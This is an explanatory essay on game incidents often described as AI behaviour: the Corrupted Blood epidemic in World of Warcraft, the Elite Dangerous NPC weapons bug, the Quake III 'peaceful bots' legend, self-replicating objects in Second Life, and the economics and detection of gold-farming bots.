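Blizzard noticed the outbreak almost at once but needed days to find the cause, according to PC Gamer. Meanwhile, its staff tried to quarantine infected players, according to Lofgren and Fefferman, who cite Reimer's *Virtual plague spreading like wildfire in World of Warcraft* (2005). They give three reasons why the quarantine failed: the disease was too contagious, Blizzard could not properly seal off part of the world, and players probably resisted. The article that ringbarer quotes reports only that players kept escaping. In the PC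 Gamer interviews, Blizzard's staff mention only quarantines that players imposed on themselves by staying in the wilderness.

Early on 17 September, Blizzard began restarting its servers to install a hotfix, a small repair that doesn't need a full patch. The company promised in a notice that Corrupted Blood could no longer exist outside Zul'Gurub. By 20 September it had admitted, in a message written as a joke medical bulletin, that the hotfix had not worked.

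Stored pets made the repair difficult, because one missed pet could start a new outbreak after the team had cleaned up the visible one. John Cash, the lead engineer, told PC Gamer that the team could either search every pet on every server in the world or add clumsy code that checked each pet for the spell whenever a player summoned it.

Players looked for their own remedies. A commenter on Schneier's *Digital Plague* (2005) said that the spell spread only between allies, and that the game stopped treating characters as allies if one of them switched on combat with other players, so switching it on blocked the infection. Someone on Slashdot had tried this and found that it didn't work.

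The accounts also disagree about what ended the outbreak. Lofgren and Fefferman write that Blizzard reset the affected servers and removed the effect. Balicer, citing a blog post from 22 September, says that administrators gave players a curing spell, which the engineers do not mention. According to PC Gamer, numerous hotfixes failed to fully solve the problem until Blizzard made pets immune to the disease. Blizzard Watch attributes this change to patch 1.8, which Wowpedia's *Patch 1.8.0* dates to 10 October 2005. GameStar's *Vor mehr als 20 Jahren machte sich in WoW eine virtuelle Pandemie* says that Blizzard removed the contagion altogether in early 2006.

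### Duration, cases and the CDC

The worst phase of the outbreak probably lasted between one and two weeks, with occasional flare-ups afterwards. *Virtual Plague*, in the Tufts Journal, published by the university where Lofgren and Fefferman worked, calls it a "five-day epidemic". That figure is too short, because *Deadly plague hits Warcraft world*, a BBC report (Ward, 2005), still described the outbreak as current on 22 September, nine days after it began. The 27 days between the opening of Zul'Gurub and patch 1.8 measure how long pets could carry the spell, but the cities were not in chaos that whole time.

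Retellings have greatly inflated the number of victims. PC Gamer later wrote that the plague spread to more than four million players, and Science Friday's *Revisiting Lessons Learned From World Of Warcraft's Virtual Pandemic* gives roughly four million infected characters. Lofgren and Fefferman open their account by saying that an estimated 4 million players "encountered an unexpected challenge". They took that figure from an analysis of game subscriptions, so it counts everyone who played World of Warcraft, not just those infected. Their wording makes the mistake easy, and they later describe a plague that affected millions of people at home.

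Ward's far more modest report from the time said that the disease had reached only a few servers and that its victims were thought to number in the thousands. Boman and Johansson give tens of thousands of deaths on at least three servers. The estimates are compatible because one character could die many times. Winters, for example, died four or five times on his first day. Neither estimate comes from server data, and a true count may not exist. GamesRadar+ writes that Blizzard knew exactly how many players were infected at any moment, but Lofgren and Fefferman wrote in 2007 that nobody had the infrastructure to record the outbreak to research standards.

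GameStar reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked Blizzard for data on the outbreak. In the usual version of the story, the CDC thought the outbreak was a planned simulation, and Blizzard replied that it was a bug and that there was no usable data. These accounts do not show that the CDC used the game to model a disease. The two epidemiology papers also lacked Blizzard's data, and both mainly propose future research.

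### Could games serve as epidemic laboratories?

Lofgren and Fefferman begin their case by describing the limits of other ways to study epidemics. Scientists cannot release a disease into a population as an experiment, so they mostly study real epidemics after the fact. They can run any experiment in a computer simulation, but the simulated people behave as the programmers assumed they would. Fefferman said in Utne Reader's *A User-Friendly Computer Virus* that models predict a disease very well once researchers know how people behave, but that they are "pretty bad" at choosing those assumptions.

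In a game, people make real decisions about an artificial disease. Researchers could set the disease's properties in advance, record every contact, and repeat the outbreak on another server. Balicer adds that they could test treatments, vaccines and quarantines without losing track of any patients. Lofgren and Fefferman's best example from 2005 is the healers who rushed to infected cities to help, whom a modeller might not have thought to include. The healers may have prolonged the epidemic by keeping infectious people alive and by catching the disease themselves and carrying it elsewhere.

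They also cite the failed quarantine as something numerical methods alone could not have predicted, because human choices caused the failure. This example is weaker because, by their own account, Blizzard was also technically unable to seal off an area, so the failure is little evidence of whether people would obey a quarantine that worked.

Critics object that death in a game has few consequences. Science News' *Virtual Worlds, Real Science* calls it "a mere annoyance", since a dead character reappears after a minute or two. Balicer himself warns that players take risks according to a game's penalties for death, and that the results might mislead researchers about real diseases. Boman and Johansson describe players who went to Ironforge out of curiosity about what was happening there. They doubt that any online game can support conclusions about real disease.

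Lofgren and Fefferman accept that resurrection "most certainly allows riskier behaviours", but they argue that players still care about their characters, spend many hours a week with them and form real friendships. They think researchers could probably estimate how much resurrection changes behaviour. They also want game outbreaks compared with historical epidemics before anyone applies the results.

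The reply is reasonable, but the correction would be hard to make. A researcher could halve the figure if players only took twice as many risks as they would in real life. But the sightseers in Ironforge moved towards the infection, when most people would presumably move away from a deadly disease. To correct for that, a researcher needs to know how people behave in a real epidemic, which is what researchers hoped to learn from the game. Games seem more useful for suggesting behaviour that modellers have overlooked, such as the travelling healers, than for measuring how common it is.

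COVID-19 brought the case back to public attention. Lofgren told GamesRadar+ that one of the main criticisms of the 2007 paper was that nobody in real life would spread a disease for fun, as some players had. He and Fefferman had answered with milder examples, such as people who go to work while ill. In 2020 he said that COVID-19 had provided many more examples of people who wilfully ignored health guidelines. According to Science Friday, some players believed Blizzard had made the disease on purpose, while others blamed pet owners.

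This answers the critics who thought such behaviour could not happen outside a game. But it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the course of COVID-19 from World of Warcraft, and someone who ignores a guideline usually has different motives from a player who spreads a virtual plague for fun. The comparison remains popular, and in November 2026 Euronews' *World of Warcraft Forever revives Corrupted Blood virtual plague studied by epidemiologists* again linked the outbreak to COVID-19.

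### How much did automated agents do?

Hakkar, a scripted agent, cast the spell as his designers intended. After that, the automated characters did very little. Guards spread the disease by standing at their usual posts, and pets did not seek out victims. If Blizzard had replaced the guards with stationary, unbreakable objects that could catch and pass on the spell, the outbreak would have gone much the same way. Players, by contrast, dismissed their pets, travelled to the cities, summoned the pets there, revived the dead and came back for another look.

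Some players spread the plague deliberately. Ward reported that players had apparently started it and then kept it going, and Balicer raises the possibility that it was the first virtual act of biological warfare. PC Gamer places the first escape on a server called Archimonde but says that nobody knows who was responsible. Each server runs a separate copy of the world, so an outbreak on three servers needed at least three escapes. Some may have been accidents, and others may have been players copying a trick they had read about.

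The event still passes the three tests for an unplanned collective event. Without infected pets the spell would probably have stayed in the dungeon, the epidemic emptied whole cities, and no one designed or organised all of it. Players who summoned sick pets in banks as a prank planned only a small part of what followed. But the event passes the first test mainly because pets and NPCs could hold an infection, and their ability to act contributed very little.

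Later outbreaks suggest that players can do most of the spreading themselves. Wowhead's *Super Spreader Debuff from Brackenhide Hollow Now Hotfixed* (2026) reports that Corrupted Blood escaped again in 2024, in the Season of Discovery version of the game. In July 2026 a different disease, Withering Contagion, escaped from another dungeon on the server Moon Guard. It lasted 15 seconds and spread to players within five yards. *World Of Warcraft Plague Kills Players, Makes Infected Spread Nasty Green Goo* (Parker, 2026) describes dozens of slime-covered corpses in an inn and notes that the NPC who casts the spell had been in the game since October 2022.

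The 2026 reports mention only players passing the disease to one another. Blizzard stopped it within hours, so nobody found out whether it would have lasted without pets or guards to carry it.

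## Did the computer pilots of Elite Dangerous invent weapons?

The computer-controlled pilots of Elite Dangerous did not design any weapons, although the press reported in 2016 that they had designed superweapons and hunted players with them. A programming error made some of the pilots' guns fire with another weapon's settings, as a programmer at the game's studio, Frontier Developments, explained at the time.

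### What players met

In Elite Dangerous, players fly spaceships through a shared galaxy full of NPC pilots, whose highest combat rank is "Elite". One ship can "interdict" another, pulling it out of fast travel and into a fight. Players who lose a ship pay an insurance charge to get it back.

The Engineers (2.1) update let players collect materials and use them to modify their equipment. Frontier's *The Engineers (2.1) Release Date and Price Drop* set its release for 26 May 2016. Complaints soon filled the game's forum. According to Eurogamer's *Elite: Dangerous' latest expansion caused AI spaceships to unintentionally create super weapons* (2016), NPCs now interdicted players much more often and could destroy them very quickly. Many players, including experienced fighters, no longer dared to fly anything except a combat ship or a very fast one. One player had lost two large, expensive ships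 called Anacondas within two hours. Another wrote that a single defeat had cost him 3.6 million in insurance, or two days of play.

Zac Antonaci, Frontier's head of community management, gave the company's first public explanation in *NPC AI update*. He wrote that a networking issue had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities". This created weapons that nobody had seen before, such as a railgun that fired as fast as a pulse laser. Upgrades from the new engineers had made them even stronger.

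### From a networking issue to a robot uprising

Antonaci's sentence was roughly accurate, but its wording implied that the AI had done the merging. Several outlets turned this into a story about the AI inventing weapons. Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016) reported that the AI had access to the update's crafting system and was "crafting super weapons". PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* said the pilots were not using recipes at all and were "building entirely new WMDs". The trade magazine MCV repeated Kotaku's version in *Developers didn't expect NPCs to create super weapons*, with a line saying that Elite's AI "hunts players".

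The crafting story probably came from conflating two features. In its list of new features in 2.1, Frontier said on one line that resources could be used to craft modifications, and on the next that NPC ships could use modified equipment. An NPC can fly with an upgraded gun without having made it.

Antonaci also made the joke that ruled out a Skynet-style uprising. Headline writers mentioned the uprising but left out the denial. One example is PCGamesN's *Elite fights back against AI's "Skynet style uprising"*, although the cause given in the article is "a series of unconnected factors". UploadVR's article has appeared under two headlines. In the AI Incident Database's copy, the headline is that the new AI is so clever that it built weapons that shouldn't exist. On UploadVR's own site, it is *Elite Dangerous Developers Accidentally Create A Skynet-Style Rogue AI*.

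Mark Allen, the Frontier programmer who fixed the bug, had already given a much better explanation in the forum thread *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Xebeth's *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016) shows that players had copied his post to a fan forum by the evening of 1 June, two days before the repair. Massively OP pointed its readers to the technical details, but Eurogamer and PC Gamer quoted only Antonaci in their coverage of the repair.

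### How a railgun came to fire 12 shots

Elite Dangerous stores the data for each piece of equipment in blocks. A weapon has one block of 40 to 50 values that control how it fires, from its range and rate of fire to how quickly a laser beam fades after the pilot releases the trigger. The game allows almost any combination of values. Allen writes that a developer could make a laser shotgun by setting a pulse laser's "Rounds Per Shot" to 12.

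The program finds this block with a pointer, which holds the block's address in memory but none of the information about the weapon. Each weapon kept its pointer stored, as what programmers call a cached pointer, so the program did not have to look up the address every time.

Before the update, the pointer led to standard data from the game's files. Once players could modify weapons, Allen changed the system so that the pointer could also lead to a new block of data, built from the standard weapon plus its modifications. The rest of the program read both kinds of block in the same way.

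The error arose when control of an NPC passed from one player's machine to another. In Elite Dangerous, the players' machines, rather than the company's server, share the work of controlling NPCs. Allen calls a machine's control over an NPC "authority", and from his description, it seems to be handed over when the NPC gets too far from the player whose machine is running it. He blames a specific sequence of events during the handover, which he doesn't detail, together with some changes meant to make the game run faster and his own minor misunderstanding of an obscure networking function. As a result, the reference to the weapon's data held the wrong address, where a different weapon's data was stored.

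In Allen's main example, the weapon is a railgun, which normally fires one powerful shot, but its pointer leads to the data for a "slugshot", which fires 12 weaker ones together. The part of the program that uses the pointer works out the ammunition, timing, power and heat for a slugshot, then sends the game a command to fire 12 shots. The next part, the weapon manager, doesn't use the pointer and has the gun correctly listed as a railgun, so it fires 12 railgun shots.

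To use invented numbers, if a railgun shot does 40 points of damage and each of a slugshot's 12 projectiles does 3, the two weapons are about equally strong, at 40 and 36 points. The hybrid fires 12 projectiles that do 40 points each, for a total of 480, but produces only as much heat as a slugshot. One forum member asked why the heat had not blown up the NPCs' ships, and another correctly answered that the hybrid had the slugshot's heat and power figures.

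Both sets of data were intact, but two parts of the program were using different ones, so strictly speaking nothing had merged. Almost any pair of weapons could combine this way. In testing, Allen saw cannons firing as fast as multi-cannons, and a Huge Plasma Accelerator, a heavy gun, firing in every frame the game drew because the program treated it as a beam laser.

### Why the checks passed and players' guns were safe

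A pointer that leads to the wrong place, known as a dangling pointer, is a common programming error. The memory it leads to often contains meaningless data, so the program may crash, or an automatic check may detect that a gun has an impossible range. Allen was surprised that in this case the pointer always led to valid weapon data. A check for plausible weapon values would have passed, because the values were valid for a different weapon. To catch the error, a check would have had to compare the data with the particular gun using it.

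Massively OP's summary is slightly wrong in saying that the game combined values with none of the usual checks. Allen says that checks existed but the data was too good to trigger them. A programmer replied to him that this is why programmers usually prefer a program to crash rather than carry on somehow.

Players' guns followed the same rules as NPCs' guns and used the same kind of data, but the bug did not affect them because a player's ship always stays under the control of the player's own machine. As Allen puts it, "it's rather hard to move out of range of yourself". A volunteer moderator asked whether this meant that the bug could not occur in solo play. By Allen's account it should not, since there would be no second machine to take over an NPC. Anyone who lost a ship while playing alone therefore probably lost it for another reason.

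Many of the hybrid weapons were also harmless. Allen says that the 12 shots could be purely visual, depending on which machine had the bad pointer, and that bursts that did damage were rarer. He doesn't explain why, but probably one machine decides what a shot hits while the others only draw it, so a bad pointer on one of the others would affect only what that machine displayed. Although a player's recording of an impossible gun is good evidence of the bug, it is therefore weak evidence that the gun destroyed anyone.

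### Harder opponents, on purpose

Frontier had meant to make NPCs more dangerous. Before the release, a staff member who signed as Michael announced that high-ranked pilots would improve much more than the rest. They would make fewer deliberate mistakes and save their missiles until a target's shields were down. If their own shields failed, they would retreat to recharge, then attack again. He said they had also learned a response to players who liked to fight while flying backwards.

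So players faced better pilots, upgraded guns, the weapons bug and several smaller faults at the same time. The patch notes make it possible to tell them apart.

| What players met | Cause | When Frontier changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Guns with another weapon's firing pattern | The pointer error | Less frequent from 31 May; repaired on PC and Mac on 3 June |
| NPCs with upgraded equipment | Intended | Mostly removed on 31 May; limited by rank in late June |
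| Highly skilled pilots | Intended | Made less common on 3 June and again in late June |
| Attacks by NPCs on players from their own political side | A separate bug | 3 June |
| Low-ranked pilots who turned too tightly | A separate bug | Late June |

Frontier began on Tuesday 31 May by removing nearly all the engineers' upgrades from NPCs, which it could do on its own servers without a patch. This made the weapons bug rarer, because its frequency depended roughly on the number of modified weapons in a session. The pointer itself was not corrected until the update of Friday 3 June, and Xbox players had to wait longer. The patch notes for that update, Brett C's *Elite Dangerous: Horizons update 2.01.02*, cover the fix in a single line about "overpowered hybrid weapons".

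The next update, 2.1.03, came out on all platforms around 22 June. AsRock reproduces Frontier's notes in *OFFICIAL Elite*, a thread on the hardware site TechPowerUp. After the update, only pilots of the two highest ranks were certain to have upgrades, and those below Master had none. Frontier called this a substantial reduction, so some upgrades had presumably returned after 31 May. The update also made NPCs pause before firing on a ship they had just interdicted, and stopped large NPC ships from ramming large player ships.

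Frontier refunded the insurance charges for every ship lost between the release and the morning of 3 June. It then announced a second round of refunds, in *Insurance Reimbursements & Revivals*, for losses from 3 to 22 June. By then the hybrid weapons were gone from the PC version, and Frontier linked the refunds to wider concerns about NPCs. This suggests that the weapons bug caused only some of the losses, though nobody has published figures showing how many.

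The "hunting" in the headlines came from more frequent interdictions and, in some cases, the bug that made NPCs attack players on their own side. It had little to do with the weapons. No account describes computer pilots coordinating a search for players or seeking out hybrid guns.

### Does it count as emergence, or as an AI incident?

The best argument for calling the event emergent is that no single component contained a 12-shot railgun. The system for modified weapons worked while an NPC stayed on one machine, and before the update NPCs had moved between machines without creating hybrids. The weapon manager worked as programmed. The superweapon appeared only when these parts ran together, just as a deadlock needs two programs that each run correctly alone.

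But Allen also admits to a mistake in his use of a networking function, so the event isn't a pure rule interaction, in which every rule works as written. It also doesn't seem weakly emergent, which would mean that the outcome could be found only by running the system. Someone who knew where the pointer would end up could work out on paper that the railgun would fire 12 times, although predicting which guns would go wrong in a busy session might take a simulation. It is more accurate to call the event a bug that arose from the interaction of several systems.

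The episode is also doubtful as a collective event. It would not have happened without NPCs, and nobody planned it, but each gun went wrong regardless of what other pilots were doing, as with the Minecraft villagers who slept in players' beds. The most collective part was the players' reaction. Many stopped flying slow or lightly armed ships, partly because of the intended changes.

The AI Incident Database treats the event as a failure of an AI system that "began to create weapons". One set of machine-assigned labels in the database lists AI as the main cause. Another set classes the event as a specification problem, meaning that the system's behaviour did not match its designers' true intentions. That is correct in the sense that nobody at Frontier wanted such guns, but the same is true of almost any bug.

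There is still a reasonable case for including the event. Automated pilots fired the guns, players lost ships, and a database of failures is more useful if it includes those that started outside the decision-making code. But the entry's description would badly mislead anyone who used it as an example of AI developing dangerous abilities by itself. The scripts controlled when the pilots attacked and how they flew, but no pilot chose a hybrid weapon or learned to make one. If Frontier had replaced them with pilots that flew in straight lines and fired at random, the same handover could have produced the same railgun.

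Part of the confusion comes from the way game developers talk. They use "AI" for all the code that controls an NPC, however simple, and they describe faults as if machines had opinions. Allen blames "a few naughty NPC's" and says that the railgun "thought it was a slugshot". His readers on the forum saw the technical explanation beside the joke, but most newspaper and website readers saw only the joke.

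### The Quake bots that made peace

In a popular story about another game, bots learned to stop fighting. Quake III Arena, a shooting game from 1999, includes bots that stand in for human opponents. In 2011, someone wrote on the message board 4chan that he had left 16 of them fighting on a server since about 2007. When he came back, he said, they were standing still and turned to look at him as he walked around. He fired a shot, and they ran for weapons and killed him, and then the server crashed. Each bot had supposedly built up a 512-megabyte file of tactics.

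The story spread on Reddit and reached the press in 2013. T3 said that the bots learned as people played, and HuffPost UK's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War* said that the bots had worked out that peace was the only way to survive. HuffPost UK later added a note, based on a tip from an unnamed source, saying that the original post was a joke. The story is therefore worth checking against the bots themselves.

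*Quake 3 Source Code Review* (Sanglard) reports that the studio handed the bots over to the programmer Jean-Paul van Waveren after its own early attempts failed. *The Quake III Arena Bot* (van Waveren, 2001) explains that each bot has a fixed character, with set values for traits such as aggression, self-preservation and accuracy. These values do not change during play, so a bot always fights with the same skill and style. During a match it tracks information such as its enemies' positions and its own weapons. It cannot learn from four years of deaths to be less aggressive, and it has no mechanism that would generate half a gigabyte of tactics.

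The bots choose weapons and items using tables, written in advance, that give each option a score. They do not use neural networks, which learn from examples, for these choices. A lightning gun, for instance, scores zero if the enemy is out of range, and 70 or more if the enemy is close and the bot has at least 50 units of ammunition.

Van Waveren does describe a form of evolution, which may have made the legend more believable. To balance the tables, a developer can give a group of bots the same starting scores, have them fight a series of duels, and rank them by their results. The program then averages the scores of two bots, usually high-ranked, makes small random changes, and gives the result to a third, usually low-ranked. After many rounds the scores drift towards whatever the ranking rewards. But this tuning procedure doesn't run during an ordinary match, and if the ranking counted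 wins, it would favour better killers over pacifists.

Bots might still stop moving because of a floating-point error, according to Graeme Devine, who had worked on *Quake III Arena* (Crookes, 2013, *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace?*). Floating-point numbers keep only a limited number of digits, so they become less precise as they grow. If a game counts seconds in the common 32-bit format and adds a twentieth of a second at each tick, then after about 12 days the gap between consecutive numbers in that format is an eighth of a second. Each addition then rounds back to the old value, so the clock stops, and a bot waiting for a set time would wait for ever.

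This is only an illustration, since Devine did not say which number might fail. He also suggested that the bots "may be blind". Neither idea fits the rest of the post well, because blind bots would not turn to watch a visitor, and bots with a stopped clock would probably not run for their guns when the visitor fired.

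## What happens when bots multiply?

The legend of the peaceful Quake bots involved only 16 of them. In other games, each bot did something fairly harmless, such as singing or mining ore, but the number of bots was the problem. Some bots copy themselves, but far more often their numbers grow because many owners each start a few more to earn money.

### The Barney bots

Allan Alford, a student at the University of Texas, ran a text-based simulated city called Pt. MOOt as an experiment. Leonard (1996) reports in the Wired article *Bots Are Hot!* that at one point more than half of its population were bots. Some provided city services, while others begged and refused to leave until someone gave them money.

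The Barney Bots were men in purple dinosaur suits who wandered around singing "I Love You, You Love Me". They began to spawn faster than the city's human Barney hunters could kill them, and Alford, who had an administrator's powers, had to intervene. Leonard dates this to 1994, though some accounts give 1993.

Leonard doesn't explain who made the Barneys or how they reproduced. He lists them with other bot mishaps of the time and says that people blamed most of these on bad design or faulty setup, so an accident seems more likely than an attack. In one case, a program that sent automatic holiday replies to a mailing list began replying to its own replies. In another, from March 1993, a program that reposted anonymous messages with a warning attached treated its own warnings as anonymous messages and reposted those too. In both cases the program's output triggered more output, as also happens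 when a bot creates more bots of its own kind.

If it was an accident, the Barney outbreak meets all three criteria for an unplanned collective event. However, the only evidence for it is a few lines in a light-hearted article.

### Why a few extra bots can decide the outcome

In an invented example, every bot makes one copy of itself each round, and hunters then remove 30 bots. If a round starts with N bots, it ends with

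2N − 30

| Bots at the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 26 | 22 | 14 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 32 | 34 | 38 | 46 | 62 |

The difference between the number of bots and 30 doubles every round. The hunters wipe out a group of 28 in four rounds, but a group of 32 grows to more than 2,000 in ten, although the hunters work equally hard in both cases. Hunters who arrive a round late may therefore be unable to stop the bots, in which case someone with administrator powers has to delete them all at once.

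Slower copying makes the hunters' job much easier. If only one bot in ten copies itself each round, the rule becomes 1.1N − 30, and the threshold rises from 30 bots to 300. If every bot copied itself each round, the hunters would have to remove 300 a round to reach the same threshold.

### Grey goo in Second Life

Second Life, run by Linden Lab, is an online world where users build and script objects. According to the blog *A nearly impenetrable thicket of geekitude…* (2006), an object there can contain other objects, create copies of them in the world, and give each copy what it needs to do the same. Users called the resulting swarms "grey goo", after an imagined disaster in which tiny self-copying machines turn the world to slurry. The blog notes that the objects needed no raw material, whereas in a closed loop like Ultima Online's they would eventually have run out of ingredients.

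Users released self-copying objects on purpose. An early attack, GriefSpawn, crashed all of Second Life, according to The Escapist. Three more attacks followed on 18 September 2006. The blog post *Grid Attacks and Approaches to Cope* (2006) describes about 160 of the objects on a single plot of land. The objects often copied themselves only at intervals to avoid detection, and moved physically to cross land where scripts did not run. Boing Boing (2006) reported that in October Linden Lab closed logins and restarted its servers in turn to deal with another attack.

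The best-known attack came in November 2006 and consisted of spinning golden rings, like those in the Sonic the Hedgehog games. The Register (2006) reports that the rings' listed creator was "Dr Robotnik", a Sonic character. The rings slowed the servers so badly that account balances became unreliable, clothes disappeared and teleportation stopped working. According to ITPro's *Grey Goo worm covers Second Life*, Linden Lab blocked logins for nearly 15 minutes while it cleaned up.

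Someone deliberately flooded Second Life with self-replicating rings, so the incident doesn't count as unplanned behaviour. The security researcher Stefan Savage said in TechNewsWorld's *Second Life Target of Self-Replicating Worm* that Linden Lab already had filters against self-copying and that the attacker had evidently found a hole in them.

Linden Lab had always limited the number of objects in each region. This stopped the goo from growing, but once a region was full, nobody else could create anything either, which was what the attackers wanted. The company therefore restricted how fast objects could create other objects and added automatic attack detection, the "grey goo fence". In *Grey Goo Fence*, Chung (2006), a user, understood its purpose as slowing an attack enough for people to deal with it by hand. In the invented example, that means raising the threshold from 30 to 300.

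After GriefSpawn, Linden Lab changed its software to prevent similar attacks, but many residents thought the new restrictions were worse than the attacks. The restrictions also affected harmless objects, and Chung warned that they could interfere with buildings and games that assemble themselves.

### How profit fills a game with bots

Most large bot populations grow because someone can sell what the bots collect. In real-money trading, players pay real money for game currency or goods, usually against the game's rules. Gold farmers collect the currency and goods for this trade, using bots or cheap human labour.

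Suppose that 1,000 bots together earn 10 million gold a day, or 10,000 each, in a game whose human players earn 15 million. A bot's daily earnings sell for $1.00, and running it costs $0.60 a day. Owners make $0.40 a day on each bot, so they start more, and newcomers join them. The extra gold gradually lowers the price. If every 100 additional bots reduce the price of a bot's daily earnings by $0.05, owners keep adding bots until there are 1,800. A bot's daily earnings then sell for $0.60, and another bot would make no profit.

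The bots now earn 18 million gold a day, more than all the human players combined. No owner intended this. Each owner compared what one more bot would earn with what it would cost, and ignored the tiny fall in price it caused for everyone else.

Bans add to the cost of running a bot. Suppose 40 cents of a bot's 60-cent daily cost is for computing and 20 cents is for replacing banned accounts, which cost $6 each and last 30 days. If the developer finds bots faster and an account lasts only 10 days, replacement costs 60 cents a day and the total rises to $1.00. Owners then stop replacing banned bots until only 1,000 remain.

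A single large ban wave has a weaker effect. If the developer bans 1,600 of the 1,800 bots in one day and then relaxes enforcement, gold becomes scarce and a bot's daily earnings sell for $1.40. Each surviving bot makes a profit of 80 cents a day, twice the original amount, which gives owners a strong incentive to rebuild.

Developers can also reduce demand for farmed gold by punishing buyers or offering them a legal alternative. If either lowers the price by 20 cents, the number of bots in the example falls from 1,000 to 600. The number reaches zero only if even the first bot would lose money.

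### What gold farms look like from inside the company

In *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018), Lee, Woo and colleagues studied this trade in the Korean fantasy game Lineage. Lee worked for the game's publisher, NCSOFT. The team analysed about six million trades from April 2015 to June 2016. They chose the server where real-money trading seemed most active, mapped who traded with whom, and used an algorithm to divide this network into communities.

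Most ordinary players belonged to one large, tangled community. The professional sellers formed star-shaped networks, in which many farmers passed everything they collected to a few central "bankers", characters who stored and sold the goods. In the 19 largest of these networks, the company had banned 65.6% of members for using bots, compared with about 10% in the ordinary community.

Some traders formed long chains instead. They made money by buying goods cheaply from other characters and reselling them. Lineage charged a duty on any character that used shops more than 40 times a week, so a trader that reached the limit handed all its goods to another character, which continued trading and later returned them. The duty was supposed to limit mass trading but led traders to form chains, though Lee and colleagues think the chains also reduced the damage from bans.

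Real-money trading in Lineage was worth an estimated $60 million or so a year, equal to a quarter of the game's own sales in 2014. The estimate is rough because it relies on prices from trading websites, and the weekly number of suspected trades correlated only moderately (0.47) with the number on those sites.

Many groups of sellers competed on Lineage's newer servers, while a few very large groups dominated the old ones. Over a year, Lee and colleagues saw demand boom and then fall, after which many sellers disappeared. This is what we would expect from the cost argument if large groups can run each bot more cheaply, because smaller groups would be the first to stop making a profit.

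More recent work from the same company, now called NC, uses movement to detect bots. *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for groups of four or more characters that follow nearly the same routes throughout a day, since one person can hardly control that many for long. In data from February 2024, the system flagged 1,829 of 44,469 characters in one game and 1,966 of 45,720 in another, about 4% in each. Using its own criteria, the company confirmed 91% of the groups in the first game and 85% in the second.

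A looser setting found about three times as many characters, and the criteria still confirmed more than 80% of the groups. Neither setting measures the whole bot population, because the system misses bots that work alone. Honest players can also look suspicious, because one of the two games has a built-in automatic hunting mode that keeps a character roaming around the same spot for hours.

Kim and colleagues also found that members of a bot group often bought items at extremely high prices, a common way to transfer game currency. In the first game, about 80% of groups with such purchases had two or more members who had paid the same main collector, compared with 1–2% of randomly chosen groups.

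The system only suggests groups, and people decide whom to ban. Son and Kim (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*, explain that human oversight prevents false accusations and reduces legal risks. Even an accurate detector can make many false accusations. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal game bot detection using user behavioral characteristics*, checked their method against a game company's list of banned accounts and found it 96.06% accurate. If a game has 100,000 characters, of which 4,000 are bots, a detector that is right about 96% of the bots and 96% of the people will catch 3,840 bots but also accuse 3,840 people.

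### What mass bans changed

On 22 June 2009, CCP, the developer of EVE Online, banned just over 6,200 paying accounts. These were about 2% of active accounts, according to CCP's own report, *Unholy Rage* (GM Grimmi, 2009), but the computing time used per player fell by 30%. The asteroid belts filled again with large asteroids, which had been unable to accumulate while bots were mining them, and ordinary players began to take up mining.

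The average price of one implant, a device that improves a character's abilities, nearly doubled. It then dropped when some accounts that CCP had banned temporarily returned and sold their stored implants. CCP then banned those accounts permanently. Apart from a few implants, the market hardly changed, and the number of trades and the amount of money traded each fell by only about 10%. This suggests bots dominated a few goods rather than the whole economy.

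GM Grimmi says CCP aimed to drive the sellers' "operating costs to unsustainable levels", the same reasoning as in the invented example. CCP also offered PLEX, which let players legally exchange real money for game currency. One player buys PLEX from CCP and sells it in the game to another, who uses it to pay for a subscription.

RuneScape, a fantasy game from the British studio Jagex, had a much larger purge in October 2011. In Jagex's *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All*, the chief executive, Mark Gerhard, announced that an update on 25 October would disable an estimated 98% of bots. It targeted "reflection" bots, which read information directly from the running game program. Gerhard presented the results at a fan event a few days later, and Engadget's *RuneScape dev panel highlights incredible success of bot bans* (2011) lists them:

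| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Gold-farming accounts banned since the update | 7.7 million |
| New bot accounts created each day | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Weekly sign-ups from China and Korea | Fell from 173,000 to 953 |
| Player activity | Fell by 60% |
| Banned accounts with a paid membership | 10% |

The 7.7 million accounts became a world record, but the figure doesn't show how many bots were playing at once. At the stated rate of sign-ups, owners could create that many accounts in about five to eleven weeks, and many may have been unused spares. The fall in activity is more informative. If bots accounted for the entire fall, they had produced three-fifths of the game's activity. Their share may have been higher, because Jagex was running bonus events that week, which presumably attracted human players.

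Gerhard's figures do not include item prices, so the effect on RuneScape's market is harder to judge than in EVE Online. The bots did not return at once because the update had broken their software, and owners could not get around this by opening new accounts. In a legal settlement that Jagex published, the makers of a bot program called iBOT admitted that they had been unable to repair it.

Bots eventually returned in some form, and Jagex turned to other methods. Jagex's *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions* describes BotWatch, a detection system, and Bonds, introduced in September 2013 to put gold farmers out of business. Like PLEX, Bonds let some players pay real money for others' membership in exchange for game gold. Jagex reported fewer bots than ever in the main game and said it was extending its efforts to Old School RuneScape, a separate version based on an older edition.

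### Bot bans in 2025 and 2026

Old School RuneScape still had many bots a decade later. Jagex's *Player Support* (2025) reports 4.29 million bans in that game during the year and the removal of 26.8 trillion gold. Another 139,000 bans were for real-money trading. In September 2025, the company changed its penalties for players who buy gold, to reduce demand. It says fewer than 1% of its bans are mistakes.

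Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026) reported in early June that Jagex had already banned more than 6.2 million accounts that year, over three times the monthly rate of 2025. Prices of heavily botted items had risen by 40–90%, and hunting grounds once full of bots were empty. The evidence for an improvement comes largely from players and two YouTubers who follow the game's bots and prices. Some simple bots remained in the free areas, and other bot owners were reportedly holding back large numbers of accounts until the bans eased.

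A rise in bans could mean either better detection or more bots. The rise in prices is better evidence that bots were supplying less, although other changes to a game can also affect prices.

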